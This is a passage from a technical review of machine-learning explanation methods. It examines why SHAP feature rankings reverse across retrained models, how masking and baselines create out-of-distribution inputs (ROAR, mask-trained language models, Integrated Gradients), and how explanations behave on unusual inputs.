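| Measured, depth 3 | 1.19 | 1.24 | 1.30 |
| Measured, depth 6 | 1.65 | 1.74 | 1.90 |
| Measured, depth 10 | 2.23 | 2.28 | 2.49 |

The correction works well for single-split trees at high correlations. For deeper trees the ratio barely changes with the correlation, so something else must cause most of the imbalance. The assumption about split counts is also rough, because the score per split varied between features by about 35% of its average in single-split trees and 66% at depth 6. Caraker and colleagues describe these formulas as order-of-magnitude predictions, but at a correlation of 0.9 the uncorrected formula is less accurate than that.

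The evidence is better for the underlying mechanism, in which an early choice of one feature makes later choices of it more likely. In *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) simulated groups of five equally important features with a correlation of 0.9. As they added trees to a single boosted model, importance became more concentrated on one feature in each group. When they spread the same number of trees over independently trained models and averaged the scores, the concentration stayed flat.

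They also compared whole rankings across 50 repetitions, using the average rank correlation between runs, where 1 means identical rankings. One very large model with about 15,000 trees scored 0.938, and the average over 30 separately trained models scored 0.977. This comparison is harder to interpret because the large model also made noticeably worse predictions. It was also less stable even when the features were uncorrelated, so correlation can't be the only reason for its lower score.

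### How often do rankings reverse?

The Wisconsin breast cancer data describe 569 tumour samples with 30 features, many of which measure size in different ways. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 models on these data with XGBoost, a popular boosting program. The features "worst perimeter" and "worst area", which have a correlation of 0.98, swapped ranks at a rate of 48%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Published analyses have reported an order for these two features as if it were a finding.

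Highly correlated features can keep their order when a model is retrained. Mean area and the mean number of concave points have a correlation of 0.82 but changed places only 2% of the time, because one is clearly more important to the models. In a set of 32,581 loans, none of the correlated pairs was unstable, including one with a correlation of 0.86. It is less clear how different two features must be to keep their order. At a correlation of 0.9, one of the paper's simulations had frequent reversals when the coefficients differed by 0.5, while another had none once they differed by 0.2.

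Part of the instability on the breast cancer data came from the evaluation. Of the 435 feature pairs, 162 were unstable when each model had its own random test set, but 102 were unstable when all models used the same training and test rows. The remaining variation came from XGBoost's random sampling of training rows. When Caraker and colleagues turned off all random sampling, every seed produced the same model and ranking, but the reversals returned when they trained on different subsets of the data.

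To find out how common the problem is, they surveyed 77 public datasets. For each one, they trained 20 XGBoost models with different seeds and looked at every pair of features with an absolute correlation above 0.5. They called a dataset unstable if, for at least one such pair, more than 10% of the models (at least three of the 20) disagreed with the majority about which feature ranked higher.

Of the 77 datasets, 71 had a correlated pair and 52 (68%) were unstable. The unstable datasets included 12 of the 34 with fewer than 20 features and 40 of the other 43.

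Twenty models are too few to detect borderline cases reliably. If a pair's true rate of disagreement is 10%, the chance that three or more of the 20 models disagree is 32%. That chance rises to 79% for a true rate of 20% and 97% for 30%. Caraker and colleagues conclude that 68% is a conservative lower bound and that the true figure is probably 75% to 85%.

That conclusion leaves out errors in the other direction. A pair with a true rate of 5% should not count as unstable, but it has a 7.5% chance of being flagged, and one flagged pair is enough for the whole dataset to count as unstable. If a dataset had 30 such pairs and they were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 90%. This may explain some of the sharp rise among datasets with many features. The survey also gives a reversal between two trivial features the same weight as one at the top of the ranking. It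 shows that reversals are common in benchmark data, but the 68% figure could overestimate or underestimate how often they matter.

### Averaging over retrained models

As a remedy, Caraker and colleagues propose DASH, which trains many models with different seeds, computes each feature's average absolute SHAP value in each model, and averages the results across models. Averaging over $f_A$ and $f_B$ above would give the two features equal scores.

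The cost depends on how close the features are. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between two features' scores averaged over all possible models, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of that difference from one model to another. To keep the risk of the wrong order below 5%, the number of models must be at least

$$M = 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

If $\Delta$ is half of $\sigma$, 11 models are enough. For worst perimeter and worst area, $\Delta$ is only about 0.15 of $\sigma$, so the formula requires about 120. Caraker and colleagues recommend 25 models as a general rule. In one simulation, averaging over 25 models reduced reversals among correlated features from 19% to 4%, but for the two tumour features it reduced them only from 45% to 30%. The paper reports no reversals with 50 models, but only 50 models had been trained, so there was probably just one such average. The formula gives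 a risk of reversal of about 14% with 50 models.

A more elaborate version trains 200 models with varied settings, discards the less accurate ones and averages the explanations from up to 30 that use the features in different ways. In simulations it was no more stable than averaging over 30 seeds. It was more stable on the breast cancer data, where Caraker and colleagues measured a rank correlation between runs of 0.925, compared with about 0.86 for plain averaging and 0.376 for the usual practice of explaining only the best model.

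If two features are equally important on average, $\Delta$ is zero and training more models will not settle their order. DASH therefore reports a tie when the difference between two averages is less than about two standard errors. The theorem does not rule this out, because a ranking with ties is not complete. A tie means only that the models trained so far are not enough to separate the features, and training more may break it.

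Averaging also does not remove the variation that comes from the data. Caraker and colleagues trained models on seven simulated datasets with seven seeds each. The choice of seed accounted for 41% of the variation in a single model's scores and 16% in the averaged scores. Most of the rest came from the choice of dataset, so a ranking that is stable across seeds may still change when new data arrive.

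In their simulations, Caraker and colleagues also counted an equal division of credit within each group as the correct answer. They acknowledge that they chose this target, and that unequal scores can be correct for a model that uses one feature and ignores another correlated with it.

### Disagreement between types of model

Switching to a different type of model can change the ranking more than retraining the same type. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, trained four kinds of tree-based model and a logistic regression on 24 datasets, then compared the models' SHAP values on the roughly 68% of test cases for which all five predicted the same class. The rank correlation per case averaged 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression. It was below 0.5 in 35% of all 93,510 comparisons.

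A smaller comparison added neural networks.

| Models compared | Average rank correlation | Share below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and linear | 0.83 | 7% |
| Tree and tree | 0.72 | 10% |
| Neural and neural | 0.55 | 34% |
| Linear and tree | 0.53 | 40% |
| Linear and neural | 0.51 | 47% |
| Neural and tree | 0.51 | 49% |

Tree and linear models can score features differently even when the features are uncorrelated. Suppose education raises income only for people with work experience. A tree can represent that interaction, so its score for education depends on a person's experience, whereas a linear model gives education the same weight for everyone. Thackshanaramana argues that no amount of data closes this gap if the true relationship contains interactions.

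The models may also have agreed less than the design suggests. Two models that give probabilities of 0.55 and 0.95 predict the same class, but their SHAP values must add up to different totals. XGBoost models trained with different seeds on the same data had a rank correlation of exactly 1.000, but this doesn't show that retraining is harmless. XGBoost's default settings involve no random sampling, so a new seed probably produced the same model again.

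Thackshanaramana proposes a reliability score for each case, which is the average rank correlation over all pairs of $k$ models that make the same prediction:

$$R(x) = \frac{2}{k(k-1)} \sum_{i<j} \text{corr}\left(\phi_{M_i}(x), \phi_{M_j}(x)\right).$$

To test the score, the study computed it from four models and checked whether the fifth agreed with them. The probability of agreement was 89.2% when the score was above 0.7 and 34.1% when it was below 0.5. The score separates stable cases from unstable ones well, but the study chose the cut-offs using the same datasets, and Thackshanaramana describes the score as a heuristic without statistical guarantees. Four of the five models were also tree-based, so a high score mostly reflects agreement among tree-based models.

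### Sampling noise on a single model

SHAP values can change even without retraining the model. For most models, the software estimates interventional values using a random sample of rows to fill in the unknown features, and often a random selection of feature subsets as well. A new sample gives slightly different scores for the same model and input, even if the features are uncorrelated.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, separated this noise from the effect of retraining by varying one random seed at a time. They used 100 background rows, a common choice, and explained each prediction five times. On two small datasets, with 392 and 988 rows, retraining generally changed the explanations more than resampling the background rows did. On two datasets with about 45,000 rows, resampling changed them more. This makes sense if models trained on a large dataset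 differ less from one another, while 100 background rows are equally noisy whatever the dataset's size.

The worst case was a neural network trained on credit data. The highest-scoring feature differed in 43% of the comparisons between two runs for the same model and applicant, although the scores changed very little. When several features have nearly equal scores, a small error can reorder them, so a check on the size of the score changes can miss a change in the stated main reason.

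On the small breast cancer dataset, Caraker and colleagues found, as expected, that retraining changed feature rankings more than sampling noise did. When they recomputed SHAP values 20 times for one neural network, 11% of feature pairs were unstable with 50 background rows and 4% with 200. Across 20 retrained networks, 87% of pairs were unstable. Worst perimeter and worst area never changed places because of sampling noise, but they did so at a rate of 40% across the retrained networks.

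For one model and one choice of background data, the scores have a definite right answer, and more computation brings the estimates closer to it. Exact algorithms for trees remove the noise completely. When Thackshanaramana ran one ten times on the same input, the scores were identical. Disagreement between retrained models needs a different remedy, because neither more computation nor an exact algorithm reduces it.

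A shortcut that replaces the background data with a few cluster centres also makes repeated runs agree, but Hwang and colleagues found that its top three features often differed from those obtained with the full training data. Because the background is different, the attributions measure something slightly different.

### Does a ranking need to be stable?

The theorem is narrower than its title suggests, because it does not apply to a report that gives two features a joint score or states how often each came first across retrained models. For the tumour data, a researcher could report that size matters and leave perimeter and area unranked, since another training run would not have confirmed their order.

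Conditional Shapley values reduce the problem but don't remove it. At the input (1, 1), they give the features of $f_A$ scores of 1.01 and 0.99 instead of 1.1 and 0.9, and the order still reverses for $f_B$. Caraker and colleagues argue that conditional values must remain unstable whenever two features have equal effects and the same causal role. They didn't test this experimentally because the software they used does not compute conditional values.

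*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) makes it an axiom that explanations should change little when a model update barely changes the predictions. By the model standard, this axiom is too strong. $f_A$ and $f_B$ make almost the same predictions on real data, but they compute different functions, and on an unusual input such as (2, −2) one returns 0.4 and the other −0.4. A method that gave both the same scores would be wrong about at least one of them.

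Stability across retraining is a reasonable requirement when the conclusion is meant to hold beyond one model, as in a study of which measurements indicate cancer. Someone debugging a model already in use doesn't need it. Caraker and colleagues accept that a fixed model has a reproducible ranking, and for debugging they suggest reporting that model's scores with a warning about instability.

The choice is harder when a lender has to give reasons for refusing a loan. Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 applications with five correlated income features and trained 25 models. For 43% of the 6,602 refused applicants, the main reason depended on the model. Averaging the explanations across models gave every applicant a stable reason. But a lender uses only one model to refuse an applicant, and if that model relied on salary, an averaged explanation that names bonuses is wrong about that decision.

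The same distinction limits their claim that auditing a single model for discrimination is a coin toss when features are correlated. The claim holds if the auditor is judging the lender's training procedure. But if the auditor wants to know whether the model in use relies on a stand-in for race, a different result after retraining may simply mean that the new model relies on it less.

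## What goes wrong when an explainer masks parts of a text or an image?

When an explainer removes a word or an image patch to measure how far the model's confidence falls, it has to fill the gap. It may use a mask token, a special symbol that marks a missing word, in a text, or a grey block in an image. Integrated Gradients evaluates the network on a series of images that brighten from a blank baseline to the real picture.

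A masked text or image can be unlike anything in the training data, as can the shuffled rows of a table with correlated columns. The model's confidence can then fall because it has lost information it relied on or because the input is strange.

### Lost information or strangeness?

Sara Hooker and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how much accuracy a network can lose because altered images are unfamiliar to it. ResNet-50, a standard image network, classified 76.68% of unaltered ImageNet photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53% on such images.

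The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore held enough information for 63.53% accuracy. Only about 13 of the 76 percentage points of accuracy that the original network lost were due to missing information. It lost the other 63 because it had not been trained on pictures made mostly of grey dots. If a researcher tests an attribution method by deleting the top-scoring pixels and measuring how much accuracy the original network loses, even a random ranking can seem to have found the important pixels.

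Their alternative is called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Score the pixels of every training and test image with the attribution method.
2. Replace the highest-scoring share, from 10% to 90%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

A better method should cause a larger drop in the new network's accuracy. On three image datasets, the basic methods plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop did no better than choosing pixels at random. Two methods that combine many noisy estimates, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did much better.

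### What retraining measures instead

Retraining brings the altered images into the training distribution, but it also changes what is being measured. ROAR tests whether the removed pixels held information that a new network can't get from the remaining pixels. It therefore applies the retraining standard of correctness rather than the model standard. Sara Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluate a different model from the one they explain. They argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very probably informative to the original model too. If accuracy doesn't fall, the removed pixels may have been useless, or other pixels may have carried the same information.

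They illustrate the need for retraining with an artificial dataset of 16 features,

$$x_j = \frac{a_j z}{10} + d_j \eta + \frac{\varepsilon_j}{10},$$

where the outcome is whether $z$ is positive, and $a_j$ is zero for 12 of the features. They then removed those 12 uninformative features first, as the worst possible ranking would suggest. The original model's accuracy fell quickly, so without retraining a bad ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until the informative features began to disappear.

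The 12 features in this example are suppressor variables. They contain only the disturbance $\eta$ and a little noise, and a least-squares model uses them to cancel the disturbance, which is typically about ten times as large as the signal. Removing them therefore damages that model, but a new model trained without them can cancel the disturbance by combining the four informative features. The test without retraining correctly shows that the original model needs the 12 features, while ROAR correctly shows that a new model doesn't.

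Retraining introduces problems of its own. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the new network can use the positions of the missing pixels as a clue. If a method removes exactly the pixels that show a bird, it leaves a bird-shaped hole. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) make a similar objection for text in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, saying that retraining leaks the correct label.

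The shape of the removed area also matters. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) removed pixels from photographs of birds in two ways, neither of which used the network, and compared the accuracies after retraining. One method removed scattered random pixels, and the other removed a single random rectangle.

| Share of pixels removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
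| Scattered pixels | 75.6% | 72.7% | 71.0% | 67.7% | 62.0% |
| One rectangle | 65.9% | 43.8% | 28.2% | 17.1% | 5.3% |

Correlation between features explains the gap. Neighbouring pixels have similar colours, so removing scattered pixels usually leaves similar ones nearby, while removing a rectangle removes those too. The rectangle is therefore a far better "explanation" by ROAR's measure, although it contains no information about the network.

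Song and colleagues then blurred the score maps of real attribution methods before running ROAR. Blurring doesn't use the network, so it can't add information about it, yet it improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, though some of the improvements were small. Methods that produce grainy maps are at a disadvantage in this test.

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, attribute part of the poor performance of attribution methods under ROAR to negative scores. Suppose stripes suggest a zebra more strongly than a tiger. In a picture of a tiger, the stripes may get a negative score, so a procedure that removes the highest-scoring features first leaves them in place. A retrained network can then recognise the tiger by its stripes after the other evidence has gone, which worsens the attribution method's ROAR result.

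Cai and colleagues' remedy is to keep the highest-scoring pixels, remove the rest and retrain. A good method should preserve accuracy. With 90% of the pixels removed, Integrated Gradients did worse than random under ROAR on three small image datasets, but it was the best of three gradient methods on all of them under the new test. Cai and colleagues take this as support for the test, because theory had led them to expect that order. Their reasoning is partly circular, since they rely on the method's theoretical reputation to validate the test and then treat the test's results as confirming that reputation.

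### Outputs that no data determined

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) raise a different objection to masking in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They agree that strange inputs are a problem, but not for the usual reason, which is that we can't tell why the network's confidence fell. They argue that the cause is clear for any one trained network, because someone replaced the words and this network responds to that replacement with lower confidence. Asking how it would have responded if it had been trained on masked texts is asking about a different network.

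Hase and colleagues argue that people expect a word's score to reflect what the network has learned from data about that word as evidence. But when a masked text is unlike the training data, the network's output depends heavily on things that nobody meant to include, such as the random starting weights and the training settings. They call the resulting explanations "socially misaligned", Jacovi and Goldberg's term for explanations that convey a different kind of information than people expect.

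One example is a classifier trained on a sentiment dictionary to judge whether single words are positive or negative. To explain its prediction for "excellent", an explainer replaces the word with the mask token. The input is then a single mask token, whichever word was replaced. The dictionary has no entry for the mask token, so no training example determined the classifier's output for it.

Suppose two sentiment networks both give "excellent" a 0.98 probability of being positive and agree on every other word in the dictionary. Because their random starting weights differed, one gives the mask token a probability of 0.90 and the other 0.20. The word's score, which is the drop in probability when it is masked, is then 0.08 in the first network and 0.78 in the second. Each score correctly describes how its network responds to the mask, but the difference between them comes only from the mask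 token.

Language models such as BERT are pretrained to fill in words hidden by mask tokens, but this doesn't directly train them how a mask token should affect a sentiment label.

### Training on masked inputs

Hase and colleagues measured how badly networks cope with missing words. They trained BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, with ten random seeds each on two tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random in one of five ways:

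- blocking the network's attention to the removed words,
- replacing them with mask tokens,
- deleting them, which shortens the text,
- replacing their internal vectors with zeros,
- averaging the predictions over plausible replacements from a language model.

Blocking attention and using mask tokens preserved accuracy best. On the film reviews, BERT's accuracy was up to 10.45 points lower with zero vectors than with mask tokens. Plausible replacements were regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method.

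The poor result for plausible replacements is surprising, since they produce the most natural-looking texts, but it is weak evidence that these texts were unfamiliar to the network. Hase and colleagues measure familiarity by accuracy, and a fluent replacement can change a sentence's meaning, for instance by turning "a dull film" into "a great film". The network then counts as wrong for classifying the new sentence correctly.

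Their remedy is to train the model on masked texts too. For every text in a training batch, they added a copy with the same label that kept only 5% to 50% of its words, chosen at random. Accuracy on complete texts fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. Accuracy on masked texts rose by as much as 22.9 points, and the choice among the four word-removal methods that took less compute hardly mattered any more.

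The explanation scores also changed. One common test, comprehensiveness, removes the words that an explanation marks as important and measures how much the model's confidence falls. A larger fall is better. The table gives this fall in percentage points for two ways of choosing the words. Random search draws many random sets of words and keeps the set that scores highest.

| Dataset | LIME, ordinary training | LIME, trained on masks | Random search, ordinary training | Random search, trained on masks |
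|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 82.2 | 75.3 | 87.4 | 84.6 |
| BoolQ | 52.0 | 36.3 | 55.8 | 31.6 |
| Evidence Inference | 47.6 | 34.0 | 42.8 | 26.5 |
| FEVER | 33.9 | 22.1 | 32.5 | 18.8 |
| MultiRC | 39.8 | 28.6 | 35.3 | 22.2 |

Every score is lower for the networks trained on masked texts, but their explanations aren't necessarily worse. Masked texts are unfamiliar to an ordinary network, which makes it easier to find a set of words whose removal pushes its confidence to an extreme. Part of an ordinary network's high score therefore reflects its sensitivity to unfamiliar text.

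Random search also beat LIME in 9 of 10 comparisons on a second test, sufficiency, which keeps only the important words and checks whether the network's confidence drops. On comprehensiveness, LIME beat random search in 7 of 10. Both methods had a budget of about 1,000 runs of the network per explanation, but random search had an advantage because it chose its answer by the same score Hase and colleagues used to judge it, while LIME fitted a linear model. Still, the results show that a method can score well on such a test with little insight into the network. The only method that consistently beat random search, which Hase and colleagues designed, also optimises the test score directly.

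Madsen, Reddy and Chandar extended the training to every level of masking. They left half of each batch intact and masked a random share of the words, from none to all, in each text of the other half. RoBERTa kept its usual accuracy on average over 16 datasets, but training took roughly twice as long and sometimes failed to converge on artificial reasoning tasks. Ordinary networks did worse on fully masked texts than always picking the most common label would, a clear sign that such texts were out of distribution for them.

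They also checked familiarity directly with a statistical test that compares a network's internal activations on masked test texts with its activations on validation texts. Only the networks trained on masks passed consistently. A pass means that the test found no difference, which doesn't prove that none exists.

With this safeguard in place, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar compared attribution methods by masking the top-scoring words step by step and measuring how much faster accuracy fell than with random masking. On film reviews, the method that scores words by masking them one at a time achieved 51.6, against 31.8 for Integrated Gradients and −3.7 for the gradient multiplied by the input. They expected masking methods to win because the networks now support masking, but the test also favours the winning method because it removes words in the same way.

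Training a network on masked inputs means they are no longer out of distribution, but correlated features can still stand in for each other, and the training may make this more visible. The network learns to use the features it has to infer what it can about the missing ones. In the running example, the outcome is $x_1$ plus noise and the correlation between the features is 0.9. Suppose a network learns to predict well with either feature missing. When $x_1$ is masked, its best prediction is $0.9x_2$. At the input (2, 2), masking $x_1$ lowers the prediction only from 2 to 1.8, so $x_1$ gets a score of 0.2. In the original model $f = x_1$, replacing $x_1$ with its average of 0 gives it a score of 2.

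When a review calls a film "awful" and "terrible", masking either word leaves the other, so the prediction may barely change and both words can look unimportant. Training the network on masked inputs is one remedy, and scores from such a network behave like conditional values. But only someone who can train the network can use this remedy, and the explanations describe the network trained on masks, not an ordinary one already in use.

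### Baselines and paths in Integrated Gradients

The baseline in Integrated Gradients serves as the mask, and a pixel that equals the baseline always scores 0. Suppose a model detects dark pixels with $f = 1 - x$, where 0 is black and 1 is white. A completely black pixel scores 1 with a white baseline, 0.5 with a mid-grey baseline, and 0 with a black baseline, although it gives the detector's highest output in all three cases.

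Evaluations can make this worse by representing missing features differently from the attribution method they test. In the ROAR experiments, Integrated Gradients used a black image as its baseline, but the evaluation replaced removed pixels with the average colour. A black pixel therefore scored 0 even though replacing it with the average colour would have changed the picture. Cai and colleagues argue that a test should represent missing features the same way the attribution method does, because the meaning of the scores depends on the baseline.

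The path between the baseline and the input can also pass through inputs unlike the training data. When the baseline is a black image, the path consists of darker copies of the photograph, and with 25 evenly spaced steps the first copy has 4% of the original brightness. In a text, the path runs between the baseline's vector and a real word's vector, through points that don't correspond to any word.

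Cai and colleagues found a case where the method failed. This time they retrained only the network's final layer, which kept the test closer to the original network. They measured how much more accurate the network was when they kept the top-scoring pixels than when they removed them, averaged over different amounts of removal. A random ranking should score about 0 on this measure.

| Method | ResNet-50 | Swin Transformer |
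|---|---|---|
| Gradient multiplied by input | 13.0 | 2.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 21.5 | 3.3 |
| Integrated Gradients with added noise | 30.1 | 30.1 |

On the Swin Transformer, a newer type of image network, Integrated Gradients did little better than chance. One possible cause, according to Cai and colleagues, is that the output may stay flat along most of the path. If the output rises from 0 to 1 in the first tenth of the path, only two of 25 steps fall within the rise, and the irregular gradients from the other 23 can outweigh the gradients from those two.

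The other is cancellation between features. Let $f = (x_1 - x_2)^2$ and explain the input (1, 1) from a baseline of (0, 0). The two features are equal all along the straight path, so both gradients and both scores are 0. Yet changing either feature alone would change the output. Cai and colleagues propose averaging over several paths, which they credit for the success of the version with added noise. But in their own example, averaging can still give scores of 0. A path that changes $x_1$ first gives scores of 1 and −1, and a path that changes $x_2$ first gives the reverse. The noise clearly helped on the Swin Transformer, but the experiment doesn't show why.

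A more suitable baseline does not guarantee good results either. Hase and colleagues used mask tokens instead of zero vectors as the baseline for Integrated Gradients, and LIME still scored better on comprehensiveness in all ten comparisons in their main results. Comprehensiveness favours methods that remove whole words, as LIME does.

### Discounting strange inputs, or repairing them

If retraining isn't possible, an explainer can try to give out-of-distribution inputs less influence. Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, give each altered image an "inlier score". They use a separate network to compare the altered image with typical examples of each class, then scale the result so that the original image gets 1 and a completely grey one gets 0.

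They added the inlier score to three explainers: LIME, Occlusion (which slides a grey patch across the image) and RISE (which covers the image with many random masks). RISE scores a pixel by adding up the model's confidence over all the masks that leave the pixel visible. The new version of RISE multiplies each confidence by the masked image's inlier score, so an image with a confidence of 0.9 and an inlier score of 0.2 contributes 0.18.

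For Occlusion, this multiplication has an awkward consequence. The importance of a patch becomes

$$p(\text{original}) - p(\text{covered}) \times s,$$

where $p$ is the model's confidence and $s$ the inlier score of the covered image. Suppose the confidence is 0.9 both before and after covering the patch, and the covered image has an inlier score of 0.5. The model has ignored the patch, but its importance is $0.9 - 0.45 = 0.45$. The correction has turned strangeness into importance, which is the confusion it was supposed to remove.

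The results for RISE were mixed. Qiu and colleagues deleted the highest-scoring pixels first and averaged the model's remaining confidence, so lower is better. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the average improved slightly, from 0.116 to 0.113. On Pascal VOC, a smaller dataset, it got worse, from 0.187 to 0.212. The Pascal VOC result improved, from 0.120 to 0.083, only on a corrected version of the test that multiplies confidence by the inlier scores. That version favors their method, which uses the same scores as weights.

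The new maps helped most clearly in the roughly 7% of cases where ordinary RISE gave nearly the same map whatever the image. In those cases, the plain deletion score for ResNet-50 on ImageNet improved from 0.411 to 0.354. Participants in a 39-person study also preferred the new maps, but Qiu and colleagues had selected images on which the two versions visibly differed, and people can't tell from a map whether it matches the network's computation.

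Another approach is to repair the synthetic inputs before the model receives them. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations*, do this for measurements over time, such as heart recordings. Cutting a recording down to its important segments produces a signal that no heart would make. Their method, TimeX++, trains one network to choose the segments and another to turn them into a complete recording. Training rewards the pair for three things:

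- the classifier gives the completed recording the same label as the original,
- the chosen segments are few,
- the completed recordings follow a distribution close to that of real ones, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are.

On heart recordings, the internal representations of these completed inputs fell within the distribution of the real data, while those of an earlier method did not. The penalty can only discourage departures from the data, although Zheng and colleagues write that it eliminates the out-of-distribution problem. Because the second network learns to produce recordings that receive the original label, it may add evidence for that label that the chosen segments didn't contain. The classifier's agreement would then no longer test the segments alone.

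### A validity condition for language models

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, make familiarity part of the definition of a faithful attribution. They define the score of an input token (a word or part of a word) as the change in the model's output when the token is absent:

$$\alpha_i = \ell_y(x) - \ell_y(x_{\setminus i}),$$

where $\ell_y$ is the model's raw score for producing token $y$, and $x_{\setminus i}$ is the input without token $i$. An attribution is faithful only if it meets two conditions. The first, agreement, requires the scores to predict the effect of an intervention, such as masking a token, to within a stated tolerance. The second, validity, allows only interventions that training has prepared the model for.

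This condition differs from the standard used for inlier scores and repaired recordings. A sentence full of mask tokens looks nothing like ordinary writing, but masking is a valid intervention if the model was trained on such sentences. A fluent sentence with one word replaced may look more natural and still not meet the condition.

Most language models predict the next token from the ones before it and are not trained to represent a missing token. Madsen and Ismail's team therefore built Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. During training, the team masked a random share of the tokens and taught the model to recover them, so the mask token came to mean "no information at this position". The model also routes its predictions through a layer of named concepts, so users can see which concepts contributed to an output.

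For input attribution, the team uses Integrated Gradients with the mask token as the baseline, and describes the path as a series of states on which the model was trained. This is true only of the path's two ends, because in training each position held either a token's vector or the mask's vector, never a blend of the two.

How much this matters depends on whether the tokens move one at a time or together. If one token moves from mask to word while the others stay fixed, the gradients along the path add up to the difference between the model's outputs at the two ends. With enough steps, the token's score equals $\alpha_i$, whatever the model does in between. If all the tokens move together, as in the original version of Integrated Gradients, the outputs at the two ends determine only the sum of the scores. How that sum is divided among the tokens depends on the gradients at blended points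 that training never covered.

Masked inputs can also be more or less valid. Steerling-8B's pretraining began with light masking and moved to heavy masking, a schedule the team later considered too aggressive. Removing one word from a complete text is very light masking, which the pretraining used mainly in its early stages.

Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. Among smaller models, those trained with more computation did better on four measures of the concept layer: how well it detects concepts, how separate the named concepts are from the unnamed ones, how much of each prediction passes through the layer, and how well each concept's favoured words match its label. By the team's measure, about 88% of the prediction in Steerling-8B passed through the layer. That share includes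 unnamed concepts, which outnumber named ones three to one.

The results support the claim that a model can learn from masked text and remain competitive, but they don't show that its token scores are right, because none of the four measures tests input attribution. A direct test based on the agreement condition could mask tokens with high and low scores and compare the changes in output with the predicted ones.

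## Are explanations reliable when the input being explained is itself unusual?

Masking makes ordinary inputs unusual, but an input may already be unusual before masking, as when a model trained on film reviews receives restaurant reviews. The explanation may then misrepresent the model by giving high scores to features that had little effect on the output, or it may accurately explain a prediction that was unreliable.

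A better attribution method could correct a false explanation of a prediction, but it cannot make the prediction well-founded if it was only a guess. *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025) avoids the issue by defining attribution only for inputs drawn from the data distribution. But a doctor with an unusual patient still gets a prediction and may want to know what produced it.

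### The two failures can occur separately

Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a neural network to predict Californian house values, using only the middle 80% of homes by income. He then trained a linear surrogate, a simple model that copies the network's predictions, and measured its fidelity to the network:

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{E[(f(x) - g(x))^2]}{\text{Var}(f(x))},$$

where $f$ is the network and $g$ the surrogate. A fidelity of 1 means a perfect copy. The errors in the table are root-mean-square errors in predicting the real house values.

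| Homes | Surrogate's fidelity to the network | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% by income | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

The surrogate became a bad description of the network for the poorest homes, although the network's predictions were almost as good as before. For the richest homes, the surrogate described the network as well as ever, but the network's error nearly doubled. Someone who checked only the fidelity would have distrusted the explanation for the poorest homes and missed the increase in the network's error for the richest.

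The experiment used one surrogate to describe many homes, not a set of scores for each home, so it illustrates the distinction but doesn't show how often SHAP or LIME fails in either way. The drop in fidelity may also be partly due to the formula, which divides by the variance of the network's predictions. If the poorest homes have similar predicted values, even a small mismatch lowers the fidelity score a lot.

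### Models that disagree about a case

One way to look for guesses is to train many models and see where they disagree, because a guess often depends on chance details of training. *Effects of Uncertainty on the Quality of Feature Importance Explanations*, by Shaikhina, Bhatt and colleagues, was prompted by a real case in motor insurance. A data scientist had several random forests that predicted claims about equally well. In some of them, past accidents appeared from the SHAP scores to lower the risk for certain drivers. She and a colleague found this implausible and chose a model that did not use accident history, which was available only for existing customers. They did not consider that predictions for customers without a history might be uncertain. When the new model was in use, it put a higher proportion of new customers in the low-risk class, and she withdrew it.

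Shaikhina and colleagues used three tabular datasets, on incomes (the Adult census data), reoffending (COMPAS) and breast cancer. For each, they trained an ensemble of boosted trees and an ensemble of neural networks, varying the starting point and the selection of training rows. They called a test case out-of-distribution if the ensemble's predictions for it had unusually high variance. The cut-off was the upper quartile of this variance plus 1.5 times the interquartile range, a standard rule for outliers.

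They then measured how much each feature's score varied from model to model. They also measured faithfulness, which is here the correlation between the scores and the changes in the prediction when each feature is occluded. These are the averages for the Adult data, with the variances in thousandths. The first three methods explain the trees, and the other two explain the neural networks.

| Method | Variance, other cases | Variance, "OOD" cases | Faithfulness, other cases | Faithfulness, "OOD" cases |
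|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | 0.07 | 0.39 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| TreeSHAP | 0.08 | 0.44 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 20.0 | 46.5 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| SmoothGrad | 20.4 | 20.0 | 0.00 | −0.02 |

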